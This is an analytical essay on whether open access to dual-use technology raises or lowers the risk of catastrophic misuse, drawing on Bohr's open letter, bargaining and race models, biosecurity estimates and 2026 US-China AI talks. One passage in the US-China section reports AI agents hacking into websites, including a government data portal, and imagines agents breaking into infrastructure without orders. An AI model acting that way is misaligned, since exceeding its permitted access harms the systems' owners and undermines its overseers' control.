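# Openness of Access to Dual-Use Technology and the Risk of Catastrophic Misuse

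## What is meant by access, openness and catastrophic misuse

Dual-use technology is technology, material or knowledge that has both beneficial and harmful uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a laboratory studying how to stop a virus also learns things that would be useful to an attacker. Governments, companies and research groups that hold such technology have to decide who else may have it and how much outsiders may see. Those decisions affect the chance of catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or comparable damage. The debate over whether these decisions raise or lower that chance began with nuclear energy after 1945, reached biology in the late 1960s and now includes software and artificial intelligence (AI).

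One side holds that each additional person or group with access to a dangerous technology adds another chance of disaster. On this view, some people and groups would cause mass death if they could, and they have been stopped mostly by a lack of means. The forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes this view of bioterrorism. If this is right, safety depends on keeping the means scarce.

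The other side holds that openness itself makes people safer, because wide access equips those who build defences. Societies that can see what their rivals are doing also have less reason to fear them and to arm in secret, as the physicist Niels Bohr argued in an open letter to the United Nations in 1950. Finally, people and states that share in a technology's benefits gain something they would not want to destroy.

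### Dual use and misuse

According to Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. The term has since acquired two meanings. Export-control law uses it to distinguish civilian from military uses, and Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, cite European and US rules written in those terms. A 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences instead distinguished good purposes from bad ones, and raised concerns about techniques that serve both human betterment and bioterrorism.

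The two readings differ on Betaflight, a free flight-control program for multi-rotor drones that Ukrainian manufacturers now build into attack drones. This is plainly military use, but people disagree about whether it is misuse, and Righetti and Boulanin decline to equate military use with misuse. The good-and-bad reading works better for questions about catastrophe, because terrorists are usually civilians and most military use falls far short of catastrophe.

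Misuse must also be distinguished from accident. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, follows World Health Organization guidance in separating accidental release from a laboratory, deliberate harm using laboratory material, and the sharing of information that makes either kind of harm easier for others. Disclosing a finding can seem wise as a way to prevent accidents but reckless given the risk of deliberate harm. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Australian government favoured publication largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Critics objected that the paper could help someone deliberately defeat the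 smallpox vaccine.

### What limits access, and whether anyone can take it back

Access means the practical ability to use a technology, including the skill, materials and money it needs. This is a stricter test than availability. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) assesses access to AI models by what a model costs to run, how much technical knowledge it demands and how well it suits the user's purpose. One example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters ("weights"). The download was free, but in early 2025 running the model on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each. Money was a smaller obstacle than that suggests, because hosting companies would run the same model for a few dollars per million words or so, and a much smaller model derived from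 DeepSeek's reasoning system ran on a personal computer.

The four technologies discussed most often in this debate differ considerably in the obstacles a person faces in using them to cause harm.

| Technology | Example of dual use | What mainly limits access | Can anyone withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enrichment yields reactor fuel or bomb material | Rare material, large plants, a national budget | Partly: suppliers can stop deliveries, but the skill stays |
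| Biology | Knowing how a virus spreads helps surveillance or an attack | Laboratory skill, more than materials | Partly: authorities can close a laboratory, but nobody can recall a published result |
| Software | A tool that finds security flaws serves those who repair them and those who break in | A computer; skill for the most ambitious attacks | Rarely: copies persist, though a repair can make one useless |
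| AI | A drug-discovery model can also propose poisons | Hosted model: an account. Downloaded model: hardware | Hosted: yes. Downloaded: no |

Nuclear technology is the scarcest of the three. In the mid-2010s, Harris's *Concluding Observations* counted 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants and fewer than ten that supplied such technology or reactors. Dangerous biological material is far more widespread. The Australia Group, a set of states that coordinate their export controls, lists more than 125 pathogens and toxins, many of them in ordinary research use. The obstacle to biological weapons is skill. Harris thought that producing and spreading a weapons-grade agent was much harder than people generally believe, but that judgement predates AI systems that can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Most cyber weapons need only a computer, but they threaten life only indirectly,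 for instance through an attack on a power station or a water supply, so their misuse qualifies as catastrophic mainly under "comparable damage".

Whether access can be withdrawn depends mainly on whether the technology is a physical asset or information. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that control has mostly worked on physical assets, because information is much harder to govern. AI can be controlled in some forms but not others. Under controlled access, people use a model through a provider that can screen them, monitor them and cut them off, but the provider can do none of this once they hold the weights themselves. A restriction can also fail soon after release. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights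 were circulating publicly about a week later, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) note in *Democratising AI*.

### Three things called openness

People use "openness" to mean three different things, and they often switch between them in a single argument. Free access means anyone can obtain and use the technology. Mutual openness means each society lets others see what it is doing with the technology. Benefit sharing means giving others the gains, with or without control over the technology itself.

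*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides access to an AI system more finely, into six levels between fully closed and fully open. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good, but openness about code and science could make a race between developers closer and tempt them to skip precautions.

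A policy can have one kind of openness without the others. For example, Seger and colleagues point out that a few designated researchers could run the table's drug-discovery model in a controlled setting while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them. Nuclear inspection provides mutual openness without free access, because letting the International Atomic Energy Agency check that a country's nuclear material stays in peaceful use does not give any other country an enrichment plant. Harris compared the rules for nuclear, biological and information technology and found that only the nuclear rules included this kind of international oversight.

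Access can also be free without mutual openness. A company can publish a model's weights without disclosing what it is training next. People who download the weights can work unobserved, which Solaiman and colleagues count as a benefit for users with sensitive data and a risk when the user is malicious. So a release that everyone would call open may leave each party seeing less of what the others do. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 position paper on open-weight AI, tries to connect free access with mutual openness by supporting openness where society can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse.

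Benefit sharing takes several forms, which carry very different risks. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing the resources for building AI, sharing the use of finished systems and sharing the profits. Giving a country computing power and training lets it develop its own capability, which it could use for good or harm. Giving it a portion of the profits spreads no dangerous capability, but may not satisfy a government that wants to stop depending on other countries. Real programmes tend to mix several kinds of openness. Atoms for Peace, which the United States began in 1953, combined the spread of civil nuclear knowledge and material with plans for an international agency, so it is hard to attribute the results to any single kind of openness.

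### The parts of the risk

The expected harm from misuse in a given year is roughly a product:

*number of actors with the means × share of them who try × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage if it does*

An analyst works this out for each kind of actor and adds up the results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Luca Righetti, 2025) does so for one scenario, in which a lone person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. (This Righetti works on AI governance and is not the roboticist cited above.) The central estimate is that about 89,000 people could make such a virus without the authorities stopping them. Fewer than one in a million of them would try in a given year. About a fifth of attacks would grow into an epidemic, which might kill 2.5 million people. The chance of such an epidemic is therefore put at 0.15% a year, with a range of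 0.02% to 1.4%.

Righetti then supposes that future AI systems coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to roughly 1%. Much of the difference arises because the newly capable people are mostly those without a doctorate in laboratory biology, who have a lower rate of trying in the model. All of these inputs are judgements, and the rate of trying is almost impossible to measure.

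*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites studies of chemical and biological terrorism in which an attack with ten times the casualties is only about three times less likely. If that pattern held for even the largest attacks, each tenfold step in size would add about three times as much to expected casualties as the step below it, and the largest, rarest attacks would account for most of the total. The paper itself calls this extrapolation naive.

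Most claims about openness concern only one factor in the product, which is why the two sides so often argue about different things. The warning about more attackers concerns the number of people with the means. Only marginal risk counts towards that factor, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what actors could already do with existing substitutes (other routes to a comparable capability). Researchers measure uplift by giving volunteers a tool and testing how much better they do at a harmful task. Uplift bears on both the number of people with the means and the chance of success.

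The claim about more defenders concerns success and damage. Whether it is true depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. A case from 2013 shows how secrecy can hinder defenders. Researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins reportedly could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Lewis and colleagues observe that this also limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. Secrecy also delayed the correction of a false alarm, since other laboratories contradicted the original findings about the antitoxins once they obtained strains.

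Less fear and a greater stake both affect the share of actors who attempt misuse. An actor's stake is what it would lose if the society or arrangement it benefits from were harmed. Detection affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. Openness can make a plot easier to detect by allowing inspections and giving providers usage records, or harder to detect by letting actors keep a private copy of the technology.

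The parts also influence one another. Lewis and colleagues report that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme, so talk about the means gave the group a motive.

### Four kinds of actor

States can pay for nearly any of these technologies and have the most to gain from a rival's openness, because fear of the rival often drives their programmes. They also have territory and a population, so others can threaten retaliation. Harris and colleagues argue that deterrence has played a major part in preventing nuclear use, but expect it to be much less effective in biology and software, where victims may never learn who attacked them.

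Organised groups such as terrorist movements have some money and can divide up the work, but they offer a smaller target for retaliation. The argument that shared prosperity discourages misuse applies to them only if their members value what prosperity brings. Lone individuals are the most numerous and the weakest. The difficulty of the technology hinders them more than anyone else, while treaties between governments have little effect on them.

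Trusted insiders are people whose work already gives them access to a technology. Screening cannot keep them out because they have already passed it, and they keep their access when the technology is restricted to approved institutions. Life scientists whose views appear in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* pointed to only one large case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

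The right policy on sharing a piece of information can reverse depending on who is likely to misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered information can circulate widely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably have it already and defenders benefit from it. But if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery may help them past an obstacle that would have stopped most of them.

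Which kind of actor matters most is therefore disputed. For biology, *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) bases its answer on the number of steps an attacker must complete. It finds that a powerful actor is the likelier culprit even though weak ones are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of necessary steps falls. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* expects AI to make attacks easier in a similar way, and so attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced actors. Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since complained that AI companies' focus on the lone virus-maker has left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", in a piece that Mauroni quotes at length in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

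## The argument that openness, trust and shared benefits prevent misuse

### Bohr's case for an open world

Niels Bohr first heard the details of the British and American atomic bomb project in the autumn of 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark to England. For the next seven years he tried to persuade both governments that secrecy would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. He gave President Roosevelt a memorandum in July 1944, wrote a supplement in March 1945 and sent a third memorandum to the US Secretary of State in May 1948. When these private approaches failed, he published his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), which quoted all three at length.

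Bohr wrote that several countries had explored military uses of atomic energy in secret, partly because they feared being left behind. A government that cannot see what a rival is building has to guess. Underestimating the rival could be fatal, so it guesses high and starts its own secret programme, which then alarms the rival. Two governments can end up in an arms race this way even if neither wanted one. Bohr also expected that simpler production methods would soon put the bomb within reach of any nation with a large industry. He warned Roosevelt that even a great lead would be temporary and might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

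Promises would not stop such a race, since a government secretly building a bomb would make the same promises as one that was not. Bohr looked to concessions instead. He told Roosevelt that the powers could be sure of each other's sincerity only when they discussed what each would give up. Concessions are hard to fake. A state that lets foreign inspectors into its factories can no longer use those factories to prepare for war in secret, so a state with such plans has more reason to refuse.

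Bohr's proposal for openness came with strict controls. In 1945 he proposed giving everyone full access to scientific discoveries and opening every major industrial and military enterprise to international supervision. He thought supervision was practical because making bomb material took special and conspicuous efforts, which inspectors could follow if they had the right to. A standing committee of experts would track new developments and recommend changes to the controls. An international body would decide, on the committee's advice, when a country could use atomic energy in industry, with safeguards to stop anyone from assembling the material into an explosive. In return, every nation could take part in the industrial development.

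Bohr therefore wanted mutual openness and benefit sharing, but not free access to bomb material. This combination suits nuclear technology, since knowing how a bomb works is little use without the material. It is harder to apply to biology, where the materials are common and the main obstacle is skill. Bohr noted in 1950 that medical science had also created means of killing on a terrifying scale. He called for "universal confidence and responsibility" in that field too, but offered no equivalent of his controls on bomb material.

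Bohr's contemporaries also mistook his proposal for a call to publish everything. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books that when Churchill and Roosevelt met in September 1944, they rejected what they took to be Bohr's suggestion that they tell the world about the project, and asked for a close watch on him. Bohr had suggested only that someone with Roosevelt's authority talk to Stalin about future control before there was a bomb to announce. No such conversation took place. At Potsdam in July 1945, after the first test, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new and quite powerful weapon. Because nobody tried Bohr's plan, the arms race that followed neither confirms nor refutes it.

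### Whether openness needs trust first

An obvious objection to Bohr's plan is that it is circular. A government will open its military plants to a rival only if it already trusts that rival, but governments that trusted each other would have little need for the plan. Bohr's own writing partly supports this objection. He told Roosevelt that the necessary concessions "would hardly be conceivable" unless every partner was assured of common security, and in 1950 he blamed the failure of the United Nations talks on a lack of confidence between the powers. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr was also certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood, and knew that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet government.

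Bohr replied that one side could move first, and that the leading power was best placed to do so because it had the most valuable information to offer and could choose when to offer it. He wanted it to act early, while an offer would still look like friendly advice. Once its weapons were ready, the same offer would look like "an attempt at coercion", and no great nation would accept it. By 1948 the talks on controlling atomic energy had stalled, so he made a simpler proposal that the United States offer immediate openness on a mutual basis and leave the details of control until later. He thought the offer would do good even if the other side refused, because refusing would amount to admitting that its cause could not bear examination.

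The first part of this reply is persuasive. An offer of *mutual* openness is conditional, so the leading side gives away little unless the other accepts, and making the offer requires little trust. The claim about refusal is weaker. A government may refuse because it is planning an attack, but also because it is behind and does not want its rival to know how far. Bohr conceded that openness would require bigger changes in countries that were building a new social order in "temporary seclusion" than in countries used to foreign contact. If openness is harder for a closed society, its refusal is weaker evidence of hostile plans.

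Secrecy was also less effective than its defenders assumed. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate from earlier work that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. The Soviet government could therefore learn a good deal about the American programme without revealing anything of its own. This supports Bohr's argument, since mutual openness would at least have given the United States something in return for information it was losing anyway.

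### The stake argument

Bohr saw a share in the industrial benefits as a reason for countries to accept controls. Others make the more general claim that the benefits themselves discourage misuse. The full argument has four premises.

1. An actor gains from an existing arrangement, such as access to a technology's products or membership of a trading system.
2. Catastrophic misuse would end or damage those gains, including for the actor responsible.
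3. Sharing more of the benefits increases what the actor would lose.
4. The actor cares about that loss and takes it into account.

It follows that sharing makes the actor less likely to attempt misuse. The conclusion can be written as a condition for deterrence:

*chance of losing the stake × size of the stake > expected gain from misuse*

If an actor's stake in the shared benefits is worth 100 units and an attack carries a one-in-five chance of losing it, the expected loss is 20. Doubling either the benefits or the chance that the victims identify the attacker and cut it off raises the expected loss to 40. If that chance is zero, even a very large stake deters nobody, except where the attack would harm the attacker's own society anyway, as a contagious disease might. This is a reason to pair benefits with inspection, as Bohr did.

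Sharing can also make an attack more likely to succeed. A country has more to lose whether it receives medicines or the laboratory and training to make them, but only the laboratory and training make it better able to attack. Whether sharing deters an attack therefore depends on what is shared. Even in the best case, deterrence requires an actor that wants to keep what it has, and several kinds of actor do not fit that description.

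Some attackers accept or even seek their own destruction. The fourth premise is false for them, and extra benefits give them no reason to stop. This matters because people who attempt mass murder are so unusual. For engineered viruses, Righetti estimates that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in a given year. Benefits that satisfy everyone else don't change that figure. They might still help indirectly, since a colleague or relative with something to lose has a reason to report a plot, but this would help detect the attacker without deterring them.

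Other actors may value the benefits but resent depending on someone else for them. This resentment is hard to avoid, because a benefit deters misuse only if its owner can withdraw it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots during the negotiation of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of them joined after the treaty guaranteed them civil nuclear technology, so their resentment meant they had to be offered more, but it did not prevent a deal. More recently, in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced AI chip it may buy under US licence, because it was trying to build its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If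 he is right, China is forgoing a benefit partly to avoid depending on the US for it.

An actor can also take the benefits and cheat, complying with an agreement in public while running a secret programme that the shared knowledge may help. Whether this defeats the stake argument depends on what the actor would gain by cheating and what it would risk losing, which can be worked out in a formal model.

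### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

In a working paper, Stafford and Trager model two states competing to develop a powerful technology. They have in mind transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance between states, but intend the model to cover other races with a large prize for coming first. One state starts ahead by a certain number of discoveries, and the game proceeds in rounds.

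1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery. Separately, it may cause a failure, such as an accident or an opening for misuse, which harms both states.
3. Any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The state that gets there first gains in every later round, the other loses in every later round, and the competition ends.
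4. If there has been no breakthrough, the state that knows more may give some of its discoveries to the other.

Without an agreement, the two states usually race, although one may drop out if it falls far enough behind. In the agreement that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and they go back to competing.

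A small example shows why the leader might be tempted to break the deal. Suppose each discovery is worth one unit per round, split equally if both states have it. The two states have ten discoveries in common and the leader has two more, so the leader earns 5 + 2 = 7 per round and the laggard earns 5. If the leader makes a new discovery and passes on an old one, it earns 7.5 and the laggard earns 5.5. If the leader shared nothing, it would earn 8. Breaking the deal therefore gains the leader half a unit per round, but it brings the laggard back into the race. The leader would then risk losing the breakthrough and would suffer from any failures that the laggard's research caused. If the deal holds, the laggard gives up its chance of the breakthrough but receives a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research.

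The pact is self-enforcing when each side does better by complying than by racing, which depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both sides comply. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard no longer poses enough of a threat to justify it. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

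Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the pact failed at every gap between leader and laggard. The laggard was content to let the leader win, and the leader, with less to fear, preferred to keep its discoveries. The Goldilocks effect also has limits. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without being offered a share of the leader's discoveries. If failures are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing with even a very distant laggard, just to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no gap allows a deal.

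Secret cheating makes agreement harder but does not always rule it out. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do hidden research while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It cannot make much use of what it finds without giving itself away, and a failure would expose it. For some parameter values, the laggard still gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. The laggard complies when the breakthrough is probably far off, or when failures are frequent or cause large losses. In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader must share something on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but the deal may collapse if the leader has bad luck in its research and has nothing new to share.

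According to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, a leader that offers a laggard cash instead of technology may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep paying. Under a cash deal the laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, so it falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery. Eventually it is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it reaches that point, the leader foresees that in turn, and the deal unravels from the end. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again. Under other conditions only cash works, so neither method is better in general.

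This result is a problem for the stake argument. The technology-sharing pact is stable because the laggard keeps the ability to return to the race, and anyone who worries about the number of actors with dangerous means will count that ability as a risk. The model also includes only two governments, so it omits terrorist groups that might obtain the transferred knowledge and insiders who might misuse it. It leaves the breakthrough with one state, without the international control that Bohr thought necessary. Stafford and Trager show that a self-enforcing bargain is possible for certain parameter values, but not how often real rivals meet those conditions.

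### What rivals know about each other

Bohr assumed that rivals would be safer if they could see each other's work. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine that assumption in a model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology. Each state has some research capability and decides how much effort to put into safety. Each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner then deploys the technology. If its safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins both states.

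The disaster in this model is an accident caused by cutting corners, so the model bears on deliberate misuse only indirectly, for instance if a hurried programme also guards its material badly. But it does test Bohr's claim that information about a rival calms a race.

Two other quantities matter. *Enmity* is how much worse off a state is if its rival wins safely than if it wins itself. *Decisiveness* is how reliably better performance leads to victory. In the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a state that is ahead by 0.1 in performance wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 2, about 65% when it is 6 and about 88% when it is 20. They expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research, when luck matters a lot, and high near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done.

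They compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each state knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. Complete ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge, because a state that has no idea whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks with safety. Real governments usually know something about their own programmes, though, so the comparison that matters for Bohr's argument is between private and public knowledge.

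Publishing capabilities can calm a race between states or intensify it. If states discover a wide gap between them, they relax, since the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they discover they are close, they cut back on safety to get ahead. When decisiveness is low, the calming effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge becomes the riskier option once decisiveness passes about 6.

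The danger of a close race is clearest in the extreme case where better performance always wins. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more in capability takes no risks. The chance of disaster at equilibrium is 50% if its lead is 0.45, and 90% if its lead is 0.09. Openness about capabilities would be a serious mistake when the lead is that small, unless the states had also agreed on some control over what they did next.

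Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy and bluff had fed a race that honest information might have prevented, much as Bohr had predicted. In the case of the Sputnik satellite, launched in 1957, public information sped up a race instead. President Eisenhower had not treated his own satellite programme as urgent until the launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States then hurried to launch its own satellite, and did so about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the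 model, and each has other possible explanations, so the cases show that both effects are plausible but not which is more common.

The model partly supports Bohr on timing. He wanted the leading power to make its offer before preparations for a race were far advanced, because a late offer would look like a threat. If early research is also less decisive, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose, early openness has another advantage, because information at that stage does more to calm a race than to intensify it. The same result counts against applying his advice late in a close contest.

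Bohr would probably have objected that the model leaves out the main benefit of openness by treating enmity as fixed. He expected openness to reduce enmity by giving people accurate knowledge of how others lived and what they intended. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that higher enmity generally makes a race more dangerous and never makes it safer in any of the three situations. If openness does reduce enmity, it could lower the risk even in a close and decisive race. Neither Bohr's letter nor the model can settle the factual question of whether contact and information have that effect on hostile societies.

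### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

Most current proposals for sharing AI's benefits between countries aim to do more than prevent catastrophe. Clare and colleagues list economic development, technological independence and diplomatic partnerships among the motives. The proposals are still relevant to misuse, because each gives the recipient some mixture of a stake and a capability. The table covers the three forms of sharing that Clare and colleagues distinguish, plus Stafford and Trager's bargain.

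| What the giver shares | What the giver can later withdraw | What the recipient could do if relations broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the profits | All future payments | Little more than before |
| Use of a finished system through a provider | The account | Little, apart from using what it has already produced |
| Older discoveries, in return for restraint | Future discoveries only | Resume its own research from close behind |
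| Computing power and training | Remote computing or future supplies, but not skills | Develop its own systems |

Profit sharing has the same weakness as the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model, because a recipient that keeps falling behind cannot make the giver keep its promise. Stafford and Trager mention hosted use as another way to compensate a laggard but do not model it. Hosted use would probably share some of that weakness, since the provider could end access at any time. A treaty or an international operator might help by making the benefits harder to withdraw for reasons unrelated to misuse.

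Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) resembles Bohr's plan in combining benefit sharing with control. O'Keefe proposes that a group of states, led by the United States and its allies, make three commitments. They would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two. The advanced chips that AI requires would take the place of Bohr's bomb material as a scarce physical input that a few suppliers can control.

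The main difference is that Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union, the most likely future rival, before anyone else, while O'Keefe starts with allies. Starting with allies makes agreement easier and could give many countries a reason to support safe development. But it does much less to reduce fear between the main competitors, and a rival shut out of the chip supply might well conclude that it has to race.

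*Voice and Access in AI* (2024), by Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues, deals more directly with dependence. It looks for ways to give countries outside the AI frontier, mostly in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia, more access to AI and more say in its governance, while taking account of the leading states' security and commercial concerns. A say in the rules could answer part of the objection about humiliation, because a country that helped write the conditions for losing a benefit has less reason to see them as an insult. Having a say does not by itself limit what the country can do with the technology, so any dangerous capability would still need separate control.

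Nobody has yet tried any of these proposals on a large enough scale to show whether they prevent misuse. Atoms for Peace, which O'Keefe's title echoes, is the nearest precedent for sharing a dangerous technology's benefits with much of the world.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to new intergovernmental talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the first round in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)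 reported that the next round would be in November.

The most concrete result is the incident channel, which is meant to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gave the example of AI agents breaking into the other country's sensitive infrastructure without orders. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would currently convince the other that it had not planned the intrusion. The danger is realistic, since OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

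A hotline only partly solves Bohr's problem of sincerity. It lets a government explain itself quickly, but one that had ordered an attack could also use it to deny doing so. The explanation would be more useful if the other side could check it, for example against the records of the company that ran the agents. Before the November summit, it was also unclear what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the text would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

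The two governments have also discussed safety methods. In November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Sharing test methods is among the less risky kinds of openness, because a method for finding a dangerous ability in a model can help the other side without revealing how to build the model. Sharing these methods also reveals little about how advanced the sharer's own systems are, so it should be less likely to provoke a close race than a full disclosure of capabilities.

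Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). China's published account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". An unwritten agreement without inspections gives neither side anything to verify, but each can point to a public commitment.

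The dialogue has so far produced very little of what Bohr thought would make such commitments believable. None of these accounts describes a working incident channel, access to the other country's laboratories or an arrangement for sharing AI's benefits. The United States moved the other way on 16 November, three days before the summit, when it tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in that lead had made him more willing to hold talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Officials had set the next round of talks for 27 November.

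## Models that count the people able to cause a catastrophe

Stafford and Trager studied a bargain between two governments, but wide access to a dangerous technology can involve thousands or millions of people, most of whom will never negotiate with anyone. Several writers have therefore tried the cruder approach of counting the people who could cause a catastrophe and multiplying that number by the chance that any given one of them does.

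### Cooper's and Sotos's models

An early version of this idea came from the Fermi paradox. Earth seems to be an ordinary planet, which suggests that intelligent life should be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of it elsewhere. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) proposed that civilisations destroy themselves soon after they reach space, because the computers that help a species build rockets also help it work out its own genetic chemistry, and eventually some individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

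The physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses a more general model that he had developed in an earlier paper on the lifetime of civilisations. Suppose that E people are each able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The chance that one person does not do it in one year is 1 − P. Civilisation survives only if this holds for all E people in every year, so:

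*chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)*

Setting this chance to one half gives the median survival time, which for small P is very close to:

*median survival in years = 0.7 ÷ (E × P)*

With 3,000 capable people and a P of one in a million, the median is 231 years. With 30,000 it is 23 years.

Sotos estimated E for biology from authorship records in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. About 180,000 people wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years.

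On those inputs, civilisation had only about a 14% chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. Its survival suggests that E, P or both are much too high. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can only make the calculation if civilisation has survived.

Authorship is a poor measure of capability. A statistician who analysed genetic data for five papers counts towards the 180,000, while a skilled technician who never published does not. Sotos concedes that an attacker might need a great deal of money for staff and equipment as well as knowledge, and offers a second count based on wealth. If an attack cost $1 billion, 2,755 people and families could have afforded it in 2021, and the median would be 251 years. At $10 billion, the number falls to 228 and the median rises to about 3,000 years. Changing E alone therefore moves the median from four years to about 3,000.

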